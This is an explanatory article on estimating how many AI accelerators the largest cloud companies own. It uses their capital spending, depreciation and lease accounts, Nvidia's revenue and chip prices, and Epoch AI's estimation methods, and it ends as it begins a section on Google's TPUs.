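# Estimating a company's AI chip capacity from its capital spending and depreciation accounts

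## What do company accounts say about AI chips, and what do they leave out?

An accelerator is a chip built for AI calculation, such as an Nvidia GPU (graphics processing unit), a Google TPU (tensor processing unit) or an Amazon Trainium chip. The number of accelerators a company can run limits how large a model it can train and how many users it can serve. Five American companies own most of the world's accelerators: Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Analysts call them hyperscalers because they operate the largest data centers. They rarely publish how many chips they have, but they must publish audited accounts every year and shorter accounts every quarter. Purchases worth tens of billions of dollars affect the figures in those accounts.

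Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks computing power, estimates who owns the world's AI accelerators because ownership matters for the pace of AI progress and its effects on society. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) lists the evidence behind those estimates: chip sales, company disclosures, capital spending, analysts' research and studies of individual data centers. Investors use company accounts to judge whether reported profits allow enough for the wear of the equipment. Outsiders can also use estimates of chip capacity to check developers' claims about their computing power. For example, if a company announces a million new accelerators priced at $40,000 each, a $40 billion purchase should appear in the accounts of whoever bought them.

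### One accelerator in the books

In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, the accounting professor Rajgopal (2026) uses a chip with a round price of $40,000 to explain depreciation. The same example can show where each stage of an accelerator's life appears in the accounts of the hyperscaler that buys it.

Ordering chips does not change a company's balance sheet (the statement of what it owns and owes on a given date). If the company cannot cancel the order, it includes the order in a total of future commitments in the notes to its accounts. Meta's note *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) puts this total at $237.7 billion at the end of March 2026. The total is a poor guide to chip orders because it mostly covers computing capacity that Meta will rent from other cloud companies, together with servers, networks, data centers and consumer hardware.

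A chip may count as sold in its maker's accounts before it is installed in a data center. Nvidia and its competitors record revenue when they deliver hardware to their immediate customer, which Epoch AI points out can be a firm that assembles servers. That firm then has to build and deliver the servers, and installing them can take weeks or months more.

On delivery, the hyperscaler adds the $40,000 to its property and equipment balance, the recorded cost of its physical assets. Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on assets that last more than a year, and it appears in the cash flow statement only when the company pays. Delivery and payment can fall in different accounting years. At the end of June 2026, Microsoft had $26.7 billion of property and equipment it had not yet paid for, up from $6.9 billion a year earlier. An analyst who added up only Microsoft's cash payments for that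 year would miss almost $20 billion of equipment. Alphabet's unpaid balance was $8.9 billion at the end of 2025, and it had grown by less than $2 billion.

A delivered accelerator cannot be used until it has a rack, power, cooling and a network connection. Until then, the company records its cost under construction in progress, the heading for assets not yet in service. Under the policy in Oracle's *Organization and Significant Accounting Policies* (2026), costs accumulate there until the asset is in the location and condition needed for its intended use. Oracle's *Property, Plant and Equipment* (2026) shows $40.0 billion of construction in progress at the end of May 2026, against $59.6 billion of computer and network equipment in service. Servers, networking equipment and fittings for rented buildings made up most of the $40.0 billion.

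Once the accelerator is ready for use, its cost moves to the line for servers and depreciation begins. Depreciation is the yearly expense that spreads an asset's cost over its useful life, meaning the number of years for which the company expects to use it. All of the hyperscalers whose policies are quoted here use the straight-line method, which charges the same amount each year:

yearly depreciation = (cost − expected resale value) ÷ useful life

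With a six-year life and no resale value, the annual depreciation charge on the $40,000 accelerator is $6,667. If the company expects to sell it for $4,000 at the end, the charge falls to $6,000. With a four-year life and no resale value, as in Rajgopal's example, the charge is $10,000. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, stresses that accounting rules base the company's estimate of the life on how long it plans to use the equipment itself, so two companies can properly choose different lives for the same hardware. Alphabet and Oracle generally use six years for servers, and Microsoft gives a range of two to six. In its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025, Amazon reports that it cut the life of some servers and networking equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of development in AI. Investors dispute whether even five years is realistic.

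The accounts now show two figures for the same chip. The gross balance is its original cost, and the net balance is that cost minus the depreciation charged so far. The figures below assume a six-year life and no resale value.

| Stage | Construction in progress | Servers in service, gross | Depreciation to date | Net balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Delivered, not yet installed | $40,000 | $0 | $0 | $40,000 |
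| First day in service | $0 | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| After three years | $0 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| After six years, still running | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
| Retired | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The gross balance tracks the physical stock better than the net balance, because a chip stays in it at full cost for as long as the company keeps the chip. Amazon states in its property table that the gross figure includes fully depreciated assets. An old accelerator that still runs can therefore remain in the gross balance at its original cost of $40,000 after its net value has fallen to zero.

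Both figures are based on what the company paid, not on market value. Rajgopal observes that a company that buys during a shortage records a higher cost than one that waits a year for the same chip. Two companies with equal balances can therefore own different numbers of chips.

When a company retires equipment, it removes both the equipment's cost and its accumulated depreciation from the accounts. If the company retires the accelerator after four years instead of six, $13,333 of the cost has not yet been depreciated, and the company must record that amount as an expense, less whatever a buyer pays. Such charges are sometimes large enough for outsiders to notice. Amazon recorded about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related costs on equipment it had decided to retire early, according to Cooper.

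### Leased equipment

A hyperscaler can also lease the accelerator instead of buying it. Companies account for one type of lease, a finance lease, much like a purchase. On the first day, the company records an asset equal to the present value of its future payments and includes it in property and equipment, but it pays the cash over several years. Under American rules the repayments of principal count as financing, as Oracle explains in its accounting policies, so they never appear in the line for purchases of property. An analyst who looks only at that line will miss the leased chip, even though it is on the balance sheet.

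Companies differ in how they treat leased equipment when they announce their capex. Meta (2026) includes principal payments on finance leases in its figure, which it expected to reach $130–145 billion in 2026. Amazon (2026) gives purchases of property and equipment, net of proceeds from sales and incentives, and reports that these rose by $66.1 billion over the year to June 2026, primarily because of AI. The two totals therefore measure different things. Even Meta's broader total counts a leased accelerator gradually, as Meta repays the lease, while it counts a purchased one all at once.

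Lease balances do not show how much of the leased equipment is accelerators. Meta reports finance leases on a separate line in its property table, at $8.2 billion at the end of 2025. Amazon's finance leases were much larger, at $55.6 billion before amortization (the equivalent of depreciation for leased assets). But Amazon had already amortized $40.4 billion of that cost, and its note *Leases* (2026) lists warehouses, data centers, offices, shops, aircraft and vehicles as well as servers. Operating leases, which resemble ordinary rental, are not included in property and equipment. Alphabet had $15.2 billion of operating lease assets at the end of 2025, mainly for data centers, land and offices.

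### What the labels cover

None of the five hyperscalers reports accelerators separately. Each includes them in a broader line, which it labels in its own way.

| Company and date | Line that contains accelerators | Gross balance | Growth in a year | Assets not yet in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, December 2025 | "Technical infrastructure" | $203.7bn | 44% | $78.6bn |
| Microsoft, June 2026 | "Servers, network equipment, and software" | $215.9bn | 63% | No separate line |
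| Meta, December 2025 | "Servers and network assets" | $98.0bn | 43% | $50.5bn |
| Amazon, December 2025 | "Servers and networking equipment" | $172.5bn | 52% | $71.7bn |
| Oracle, May 2026 | "Computer, network, machinery and equipment" | $59.6bn | 97% | $40.0bn |

Alphabet's label is the broadest, since technical infrastructure includes the land and buildings of its data centers. According to a footnote, servers and network equipment make up approximately 60% of the total, or about $122 billion. That percentage is rounded, and each percentage point is about $2 billion, enough to buy some 50,000 accelerators at $40,000 each. The footnote gives the same 60% for 2024 and 2025, so it does not show whether the mix shifted toward servers as the total grew by $62 billion.

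Microsoft's equipment line also includes software. Its property note has no line for construction in progress, so readers can't separate equipment in use from equipment not yet in service. Amazon and Meta use narrower labels, but these still cover switches, cables and the ordinary servers that run shops, social networks and databases. Totals for assets not yet in service are even harder to interpret because they combine unfinished data centers with servers that haven't been installed, though Oracle at least names servers among the main contents of its total.

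The five lines add up to about $670 billion at cost, counting only 60% of Alphabet's figure, but the accounts do not show what share was spent on accelerators. Any estimate depends on that share. At $40,000 per accelerator, Meta would own about 2.5 million if it had spent all of its $98.0 billion on them, 1.2 million if it had spent half, and about 600,000 if it had spent a quarter.

American accounting rules do little to narrow this. Cooper explains that international standards require a company to depreciate each significant part of an asset separately, but American standards do not. A company may therefore depreciate a whole server on one schedule, including its accelerators, ordinary processors, memory and casing. A new American rule will soon require companies to show how much depreciation is included in each expense category. It applies to Alphabet's accounts for 2027 and to Microsoft's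 and Oracle's for fiscal 2028. Outsiders may then see how much of Microsoft's depreciation belongs to research and development, where the company books the cost of AI training. But the companies' descriptions of the rule do not mention a breakdown by type of equipment.

Some AI chips are missing from the operator's property balance because another company paid for them. Oracle (2026) reports that in some large AI contracts the customer buys the GPUs and supplies them to Oracle. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, rent most of the chips they use, so those chips appear in the accounts of cloud companies.

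### From chips to computing power

An exact count of accelerators would still leave the question of how much computing they can do, since a new chip can perform several times as many operations per second as an old one. Analysts often convert every chip into H100-equivalents, or H100e, with Nvidia's H100 GPU as the yardstick. Epoch AI takes the peak number of 8-bit operations that a chip can perform, divides it by the H100's figure and multiplies by the number of chips:

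H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Epoch AI converts chips to H100 equivalents (H100e) by comparing their speed in calculations with 8-bit numbers, or 16-bit numbers for chips that cannot work at 8 bits. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so one million TPUv7s amount to about 2.3 million H100e. A company with 100,000 H100s and 100,000 TPUv7s has 200,000 accelerators but about 330,000 H100e, so mistaking the H100e figure for a chip count would overstate the number of accelerators by about 65%.

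H100e compares chips by the peak speeds in their specifications, which real work seldom reaches. It also ignores memory and the connections between chips, both of which affect how fast a model runs. These weaknesses matter most when the chips come from different makers. Epoch AI warns that its figures for the Chinese company Huawei may be affected, because Huawei's chips may perform differently in practice from their rated speed. H100e works well enough for following the growth of one company's fleet or comparing fleets of similar chips, but a 10% gap between a fleet of TPUs and a fleet of Nvidia GPUs means little.

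Analysts can use company accounts to estimate AI chip capacity in three ways. They can divide the chip sellers' revenue by an average selling price, then allocate the resulting chips among the buyers. They can estimate how much of a buyer's capital spending went on accelerators and divide that amount by the cost of each one. Or they can use the server balance on the buyer's balance sheet and the depreciation charged against it, which indicate how much equipment is in service and roughly how old it is.

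## How many Nvidia chips has a company bought, judging from Nvidia's revenue?

Nvidia sells most of the world's accelerators and reports its data center revenue, which includes accelerator sales to all buyers, every quarter. It does not regularly report how many chips it ships, their prices or which company ends up with them, so analysts have to estimate these from other evidence.

Epoch AI has published a model that does this one chip generation at a time:

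units = data center revenue × compute share × hardware share × generation's share ÷ average selling price

The average selling price is Nvidia's revenue from a chip divided by the number it sold. The other terms remove revenue from other products, such as cables, software or other generations of chip.

In 2024, Epoch AI used a simpler version. It took Nvidia's data center revenue from the start of 2022 to mid-2024, about $111 billion, and assumed that 80–85% of it came from accelerators. It treated every chip sold in 2022 as an A100, then the flagship, and every later one as an H100. Dividing the accelerator revenue by the price of each chip gave the equivalent of roughly 3 million H100s. This was reasonable while one product dominated sales. By early 2025, Nvidia was selling some accelerators for about $12,000 and others for nearly $40,000 in the same quarter, so using a single price would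 have given a badly wrong count.

### From data center revenue to chip revenue

Nvidia's data center business sells GPUs, complete servers, and the switches and cables that connect them. Nvidia counts GPU sales as compute revenue and sales of most of the connecting equipment as networking revenue. The figures below come from Epoch AI up to October 2025 and from Nvidia for the quarter to April 2026.

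| Period | Data center revenue | Compute revenue | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 (February 2022 to January 2023) | $15.0bn | $11.3bn | 75% |
| Fiscal 2024 | $47.5bn | $38.9bn | 82% |
| Fiscal 2025 | $115.3bn | $102.3bn | 89% |
| First three quarters of fiscal 2026 | $131.4bn | $111.0bn | 84% |
| Quarter to April 2026 | $75.2bn | $60.4bn | 80% |

The compute share varies, so an analyst who applied a flat 82% to fiscal 2025 would miss almost $8 billion of compute revenue, or about 275,000 H100s. The share has been falling lately because networking revenue is growing faster. In the year to April 2026, networking revenue rose by 199% and compute revenue by 77%.

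Nvidia's compute revenue includes some software and cloud rental as well as hardware. These brought in about $2 billion of the roughly $100 billion total in 2024, so Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of compute revenue comes from hardware.

Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ending October 25, 2026, nearly as much as in all of fiscal 2025. If compute still made up 80% of that revenue, it accounted for about $86 billion.

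Nvidia's quarters are not all the same length, which can distort comparisons between them. Its fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January, and the final quarter of fiscal 2027 will have 14 weeks instead of 13 (Nvidia, 2026). The company expects total revenue of about $130 billion for that quarter, which is 12% more than in the previous quarter but only about 4% more per week.

### Which chips the money bought

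Nvidia's executives often describe the product mix when they present quarterly results, and Epoch AI turns their remarks into percentages. The Hopper generation (the H100 and later H200) brought in about 80% of compute revenue in 2023 and 2024. Its successor, Blackwell, brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and nearly 70% of data center compute revenue in the next. In the quarter to October 2025, about two-thirds of Blackwell revenue came from an upgraded version, the B300. Hopper revenue fell to about $2 billion that quarter, according to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call.

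Nvidia also designed weaker chips for China to comply with American export rules. The A800 and H800 made up around 20% of sales until the United States banned them in October 2023. The H20, a heavily downgraded Hopper, made up about 13% from February 2024 to April 2025. Since then, sales to China have been almost negligible. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, Nvidia reported about $60 million in H20 revenue under new export licenses and none yet from licensed H200 sales. In its latest forecast, Nvidia assumes no data center compute revenue from China.

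Epoch AI's split counts H100s and H200s together because Nvidia never reported them separately, although the H200 has more memory and probably costs more. It also assumes no sales of the L40, a lesser data center GPU, so any L40 revenue is included in the Hopper total.

### What a chip sells for

Price is the weakest part of the model. Nvidia negotiates prices with its large customers, and the DGX A100 server of 2020 may have been its last flagship AI product with a list price. It cost $199,000 for eight GPUs, or about $25,000 each, while a separate A100 sold for around $10,000 in 2023. Much of the confusion in published prices comes from this difference between the price of a chip alone and the price per chip of a server.

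The model needs Nvidia's compute revenue per chip shipped, which lies between the price of a GPU alone and the price of a complete server per GPU. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a complete H100 server costs about 38% more than its eight GPUs. But companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most servers and keep the revenue from the remaining parts. Epoch AI infers from a 2023 report that parts other than GPUs made up less than 10% of Nvidia's data center revenue, and it widens its price ranges to allow for them.

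| Chip | Period | Price range | Central price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 | $12,200 |
| H100 and H200 | 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | $30,700 |
| H100 and H200 | 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | $28,200 |
| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | $25,600 |
| H20 | 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | $12,200 |
| H20 | 2025 | $10,000–13,000 | $11,400 |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | 2025 | $33,000–42,000 | $37,200 |
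| GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2025 | $38,000–49,000 | $43,200 |

The central price is the geometric mean, the square root of the low price times the high one.

Epoch AI's price range for Hopper chips in 2024 is higher than some of the reported prices it draws on. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis put the H100 at $20,000–23,000 in September 2024, after a price cut. Epoch AI chose a higher range because Nvidia also earns money from server parts, and because the H200's extra memory could have added about $4,000 to its price.

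The best evidence for the price of a Blackwell chip is the price of a whole rack. Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips in a system called the NVL72, which holds 72 GPUs along with ordinary processors and networking. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB200 rack costs $3.2–3.5 million, or $44,000–49,000 per GPU, while the bank HSBC puts it at $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. Some of that money goes to Nvidia's networking line and to other suppliers, so Epoch AI uses a lower range than SemiAnalysis's figures alone would suggest.

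It also estimates the price from the cost of production. A B200 costs Nvidia roughly $6,400 to make, and dividing a cost by one minus the gross margin gives a price:

price = $6,400 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = $25,600

At an 80% margin, the price would be $32,000. These figures fall below the range in the table, but the calculation covers only the GPU, not the rest of the rack, and Nvidia does not publish margins for individual chips. Epoch AI considers this method less credible than reported prices.

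Press reports of large orders help only when it is clear what the money covers. Epoch AI cites a report that Google ordered 400,000 GB200s for about $15 billion, or $37,500 each, which is almost exactly the central price. The Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on the same number of GB200s for a data center in Texas. That is $100,000 each, about twice what a rack costs per GPU, so the total probably includes other equipment or a later expansion.

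Nvidia's 2026 accounts do not establish its chip prices. Its gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, slightly higher than a year earlier, which gives no sign of heavy discounting, but that figure covers everything the company sells. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) also lists five cloud companies receiving Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, so any count for the second half of 2026 needs a price for Rubin as well.

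### One fiscal year, step by step

In fiscal 2025, which ran from February 2024 to January 2025, Nvidia sold three kinds of chip at very different prices. Its compute revenue was $102.3 billion. If 97% of that came from hardware, the middle of Epoch AI's range, hardware revenue was $99.2 billion. Blackwell accounted for $11.0 billion, all in the last quarter. The H20 accounted for 13% of hardware revenue, or $12.9 billion, and the remaining $75.3 billion came from the H100 and H200.

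| Chip | Revenue | Units at high price | Units at central price | Units at low price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75.3bn | 2.35 million | 2.67 million | 3.01 million |
| H20 | $12.9bn | 0.86 million | 1.06 million | 1.29 million |
| Blackwell | $11.0bn | 0.26 million | 0.30 million | 0.33 million |
| Total | $99.2bn | 3.5 million | 4.0 million | 4.6 million |

The H20 brought in 13% of the revenue but made up about 26% of the units. Dividing the whole $99.2 billion by the Hopper price would give 3.5 million chips, half a million too few, and would overstate the chips' computing power because the H20 is much weaker.

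Two outside figures support the central column. Analysts quoted by Reuters estimated that Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024 for more than $12 billion. Epoch AI's figure for Hopper sales in 2024 is about 2.7 million chips.

The outer columns assume that every price is wrong in the same direction, which is unlikely. Epoch AI instead runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the number of chips. Epoch AI then reports the median result and the range around it.

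The same arithmetic gives a rough update for 2026. In the quarter to April, Nvidia's compute hardware brought in about $58.6 billion. If Nvidia sold only GB300s at $38,000–49,000, it shipped 1.2–1.5 million. For the quarter to October 2026, an 80% compute share and the same prices would give 1.7–2.2 million. The later estimate is less certain because some of that revenue came from Rubin.

### Jensen Huang's count

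In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed shipment figures that can be compared with these estimates. He said Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, excluding China. For Blackwell, he was counting dies, the separate pieces of silicon. Each Blackwell GPU contains two, so the Blackwell total was 3 million GPUs.

| Generation, excluding China | Epoch AI's model | Huang | Difference |
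|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |

The Hopper counts are close, but they rest on different revenue figures. Huang put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, which makes the average price $25,000. Epoch AI's split of Nvidia's revenue gives Hopper about $126 billion, which would buy 5 million chips at that price. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million because its average price is closer to $30,000. Epoch AI raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly because of Huang's count, so the Hopper comparison is not an independent test.

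Rounding may explain some of the missing $26 billion. Huang may have left out server parts that Nvidia counts as compute revenue, and software may bring in more than Epoch AI assumes. L40 sales could explain a little, but one analyst forecast only $2–3 billion of them in 2023. Epoch AI may also have assigned too little revenue to the A100 and Blackwell.

The Blackwell gap is more informative, since Epoch AI set those prices from other evidence. Rounding does not explain it, because 2.54 million GPUs would be about 5 million dies and Huang said 6 million. The model may split revenue wrongly between generations, as it has too many Hoppers and too few Blackwells. But moving the revenue from the 300,000 extra Hoppers, about $8.4 billion at the 2024 price, would add only about 210,000 Blackwells, which is less than half of the gap. Nvidia's comments on the split in 2025 were also fairly specific,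 which counts against this explanation.

The rest of the difference probably comes from price. The model's Blackwell revenue is about $100 billion, or roughly $39,400 per GPU. If the same revenue came from three million GPUs, each would cost about $33,400. That lower price is plausible because Huang said in March 2024 that a B200 sold separately would cost $30,000–40,000, while the model prices every Blackwell as part of a larger, more expensive system. The model may also assume too many GB300s, the most expensive version. If either explanation is right, the 2026 estimates above are also somewhat low.

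### Whose name is on the invoice

Estimating one company's purchases requires dividing Nvidia's revenue among its buyers. American companies must disclose customers that bring in 10% or more of revenue, but Nvidia doesn't name them. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reports that one direct customer accounted for 22% of total revenue in fiscal 2026 and another for 14%. Those shares are worth about $47.5 billion and $30 billion. In the first half of fiscal 2027, three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026).

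The direct customers behind these percentages may not be companies like Microsoft and Meta. A direct customer is whoever buys from Nvidia itself, and Nvidia's *Segment Information* includes distributors and server manufacturers as well as cloud companies and AI developers. An indirect customer buys Nvidia's products through a direct one. If Microsoft orders servers from the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn, Foxconn is the direct customer for the GPUs inside them and Microsoft is the indirect one. Microsoft can also buy other GPUs directly, in which case its purchases are spread over several lines of Nvidia's accounts.

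A 10% customer may therefore be an assembler that will never run the chips. About 20% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026 came from customers headquartered in Taiwan, and Epoch AI presumes that Foxconn accounts for much of it. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data center revenue from Taiwanese customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe. The 22% customer is probably not Taiwanese, since it bought about as much as all the Taiwanese customers combined. It could still be an American assembler such as Dell or Supermicro.

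Nvidia's revenue by country has the same problem. Since late 2025, Nvidia has assigned each sale to the country where the direct customer is headquartered, which may not be where the chips end up.

Nvidia estimates what its indirect customers buy, using purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data. It says some of these customers each account for 10% or more of its revenue. It probably also uses these estimates when it states how much of its business comes from the largest cloud companies.

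### How much goes to hyperscalers

For several years, Nvidia told investors that its biggest customers made up about half of data center revenue, but the terms it used for them did not always cover the same companies. Epoch AI interprets "large cloud service providers" as four of the five hyperscalers, leaving out Meta because it did not run a large public cloud. "Hyperscalers" means all five, as Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, confirmed in early 2026.

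If the four cloud companies buy 50% of Nvidia's chips and Meta buys about another 10%, the five together buy about 60%. The difference between 50% and 60% is worth billions of dollars.

In 2026, Nvidia began dividing its reported data center revenue by type of customer. It defines the new Hyperscale category as public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies. The other category, AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise, covers national AI projects, ordinary companies, and neoclouds such as CoreWeave, whose main business is renting out accelerators. Nvidia also recalculated earlier quarters, so readers can now compare its old statements with actual revenue. The Hyperscale figure for July 2026 comes from Fortune (2026) and the one for October 2026 from secwatch.observer.

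| Quarter ending | Data center revenue | Hyperscale revenue | Hyperscale share | Nvidia's statement at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | $26.3bn | $10.6bn | 40% | Cloud providers, about 45% |
| January 2025 | $35.6bn | $19.1bn | 54% | Large cloud providers, about 50% |
| April 2025 | $39.1bn | $17.6bn | 45% | Large cloud providers, just under 50% |
| July 2025 | $41.1bn | $23.9bn | 58% | Large cloud providers, about 50% |
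| October 2025 | $51.2bn | $30.3bn | 59% | None |
| January 2026 | $62.3bn | $33.8bn | 54% | Top five, slightly over 50% |
| April 2026 | $75.2bn | $37.9bn | 50% | |
| July 2026 | $89.0bn | $48.7bn | 55% | |
| October 2026 | $107.6bn | $60.1bn | 56% | |

In the quarters to July 2024 and April 2025, the new category is smaller than the old figure for large clouds alone, even though it adds Meta. Nvidia must have defined the categories differently or revised its view of who the end customers were. Subtracting the old figure from the new one is therefore not a reliable way to find Meta's share. It gives about 4% for the quarter to January 2025, less than zero for April and 8% for July.

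The Hyperscale share of Nvidia's data center business has stayed between 50% and 60% since mid-2025. According to Fortune, Kress told investors in August 2026 that other customers would make up roughly half of that business. But their share in the next quarter was 44%.

### Dividing the hyperscalers' half

For individual companies, Epoch AI starts from two outside estimates. Bloomberg analysts estimated each buyer's share of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025, and the research firm Omdia estimated how many Nvidia AI chips each company bought in 2024. Epoch AI uses Omdia's figures only for the proportions between buyers, and scales them so that the five companies together account for 45% of Nvidia's revenue.

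| Buyer | Bloomberg, share of total revenue | Omdia, chips in 2024 | Omdia, scaled to share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 18% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 8.4% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 7.4% |
| Alphabet | 5.6% | 169,000 | 6.3% |
| Oracle | Not given | 125,000 | 4.7% |

The two sources agree well, though Epoch AI chose the 45% figure partly based on Bloomberg's total. Omdia adds the ratios between buyers, which show Microsoft buying more than twice as many chips as anyone else.

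Both sets of percentages are shares of Nvidia's total revenue, which includes gaming chips that hyperscalers do not buy in bulk. Data center sales made up about 88% of total revenue in 2024, so 19% of total revenue is 19 ÷ 0.88, or between 21% and 22%, of data center revenue. After rounding, Epoch AI uses 21% for Microsoft, 11% for Meta and 8% each for Amazon and Google.

Nvidia's sales grew so quickly in 2025 that estimates of each company's share of those sales in 2024 could not be reused without adjustment. The 2024 shares gave Microsoft, Amazon and Google a combined 37% and Oracle probably less than 8%, too little to match Nvidia's statement that the large cloud companies made up half of its sales. Epoch AI therefore raised Amazon and Google to about 9% each and put Oracle at 7–8%. It kept Microsoft at about 21%. It raised Meta to about 13%, because Meta's capital spending had grown too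 fast for its share of Nvidia's sales to have stayed constant. For the quarter to January 2026, it reduced all of the shares until they added up to 53%.

Epoch AI wrote this method in April 2026, before Nvidia published its new breakdown. From Nvidia's earlier statements, Epoch AI estimated that the five hyperscalers accounted for about 60% of revenue in the first three quarters of fiscal 2026 and 53% in the last, or 58% for the year. The new breakdown puts the Hyperscale category at 54.5% for the year, and nearly all of the difference comes from the quarter ending in April 2025. If that category covers the same five companies, Epoch AI's shares for the year are about 6% too high on average, and Microsoft's should be closer to 20% than 21%.

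The split among the five companies is less certain than their total. Epoch AI treats Amazon and Google alike because it lacks better evidence, although both also make their own chips and one may have cut its Nvidia purchases more than the other. Each reportedly ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks, so a collapse in either company's share is unlikely. Only Omdia offers an estimate for Oracle in 2024.

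The buyers outside this group are harder to identify. Nvidia attributed about 15% of its 2025 data center revenue to "sovereign AI", meaning computing projects promoted by governments outside the United States, but neoclouds own many of these projects. Chips that Nvidia records as sales to other countries can also be smuggled into China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e during 2024 and 2025, and assumes that none came from Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers.

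### The bulk discount

A company that accounts for 20% of Nvidia's chip revenue bought more than 20% of the chips if it paid less per chip than the average buyer. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay about 5–10% less than neoclouds for Hopper and Blackwell servers. Epoch AI uses this gap to adjust its chip counts.

Let P be the full price, d the hyperscalers' discount and h the share of chips that they buy. Hyperscalers pay P(1 − d) and everyone else pays P. The average price across all buyers is then:

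average price = h × P(1 − d) + (1 − h) × P = P(1 − h·d)

Dividing a hyperscaler's spending by this average gives too few chips, because the hyperscaler's own price is lower. The correction is the ratio of the two prices:

correction = P(1 − h·d) ÷ P(1 − d) = (1 − h·d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at 50%, the results are:

- for a 5% discount, 0.975 ÷ 0.95 = 1.026
- for a 10% discount, 0.95 ÷ 0.90 = 1.056

A hyperscaler therefore gets about 3–6% more chips than its spending would buy at the average price. This correction is only about half the size of the discount because hyperscalers buy half the chips, so their low price already lowers the average. If they bought every chip, the average would be their own price and no correction would be needed.

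Strictly, h is a share of chips, while Nvidia reports shares of revenue. Treating the 50% as a share of revenue changes the result for a 10% discount from 1.056 to 1.053, which is negligible compared with the uncertainty in prices.

### Microsoft's chips

These steps give a count for Microsoft in fiscal 2025:

1. Microsoft's 21% of Nvidia's $115.3 billion data center revenue is $24.2 billion.
2. Compute made up 89% of that revenue and hardware 97% of compute, which leaves $20.8 billion for chips.
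3. Outside China, Nvidia sold 2.97 million chips for $86.3 billion, an average of $29,100 each. At that price, $20.8 billion buys about 715,000.
4. A bulk-discount correction of 1.04 raises the count to about 745,000.

Varying only the prices within their ranges gives estimates from 650,000 to 850,000 chips. Changing Microsoft's share by one percentage point changes the estimate by about 35,000.

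Multiplying the 2.97 million chips by 21% in the third step would give only about 620,000, which is too low. The 21% is Microsoft's share of revenue including sales to China. Microsoft did not buy H20s, so its share of the remaining revenue was larger, about 24%.

Omdia's figure for Microsoft in 2024 is 485,000, more than a third lower than the 745,000 estimate, although the two agree on Microsoft's share of Nvidia's sales. Epoch AI notes that Omdia's totals for Nvidia's 2024 sales are well below its own and may cover only part of the year. The 745,000 also includes about 75,000 Blackwells, if Microsoft bought the same mix of chips as other customers.

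For 2026, Nvidia's accounts give the hyperscalers' combined purchases but not each company's. Hyperscale revenue was about $147 billion in the nine months from February to October. If Microsoft still accounted for 35% of hyperscaler purchases, as Epoch AI's 2025 shares imply, it spent about $52 billion, including about $40 billion on compute hardware. At GB300 prices and with the same discount correction, that comes to between 860,000 and 1.1 million GPUs. Nvidia has sold these chips, but some will not yet have reached Microsoft's data centers.

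Microsoft also buys accelerators from AMD, Nvidia's closest competitor in selling chips to a range of customers. AMD reports revenue from its Instinct accelerators and ordinary server processors as one figure, so Epoch AI has to estimate Instinct's part. AMD disclosed that Instinct brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. It gave no such figure for the second quarter of 2025, when Epoch AI estimates Instinct revenue at $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion. The main Instinct chip of 2024, the MI300X, sold for $10,000–15,000, so $5 billion would buy at most 330,000 to 500,000 of them. Omdia attributes about 50% of that year's MI300X purchases to Meta, 30% to Microsoft and just over 10% to Oracle. Epoch AI treats the Meta and Microsoft shares as high estimates, and for 2025 it uses a range of 30% to 60% for Meta. On Omdia's figures, Microsoft bought no more than about 100,000 to 150,000 MI300Xs in 2024,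 compared with some 745,000 Nvidia chips over almost the same twelve months.

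## How are Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips counted when they are rarely sold?

Dividing revenue by price gives an estimate of how many chips Nvidia sells, because Nvidia reports its chip revenue. Google and Amazon design accelerators mainly for their own data centers, and through 2025 neither is known to have sold its chips to outsiders. When Google rents out a TPU, it records the rent as cloud revenue and keeps the chip in its property balance at the price it paid. Neither company publishes what it pays for its chips.

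Google does, however, buy its TPUs from another company. It designs the overall architecture, and the American chip company Broadcom turns this into a physical design and orders the chips from the manufacturer TSMC. Google's purchases are therefore part of Broadcom's revenue, which Epoch AI uses to estimate the number of TPUs:

units = Broadcom's AI revenue × custom chips' share × Google's share ÷ average price of a TPU

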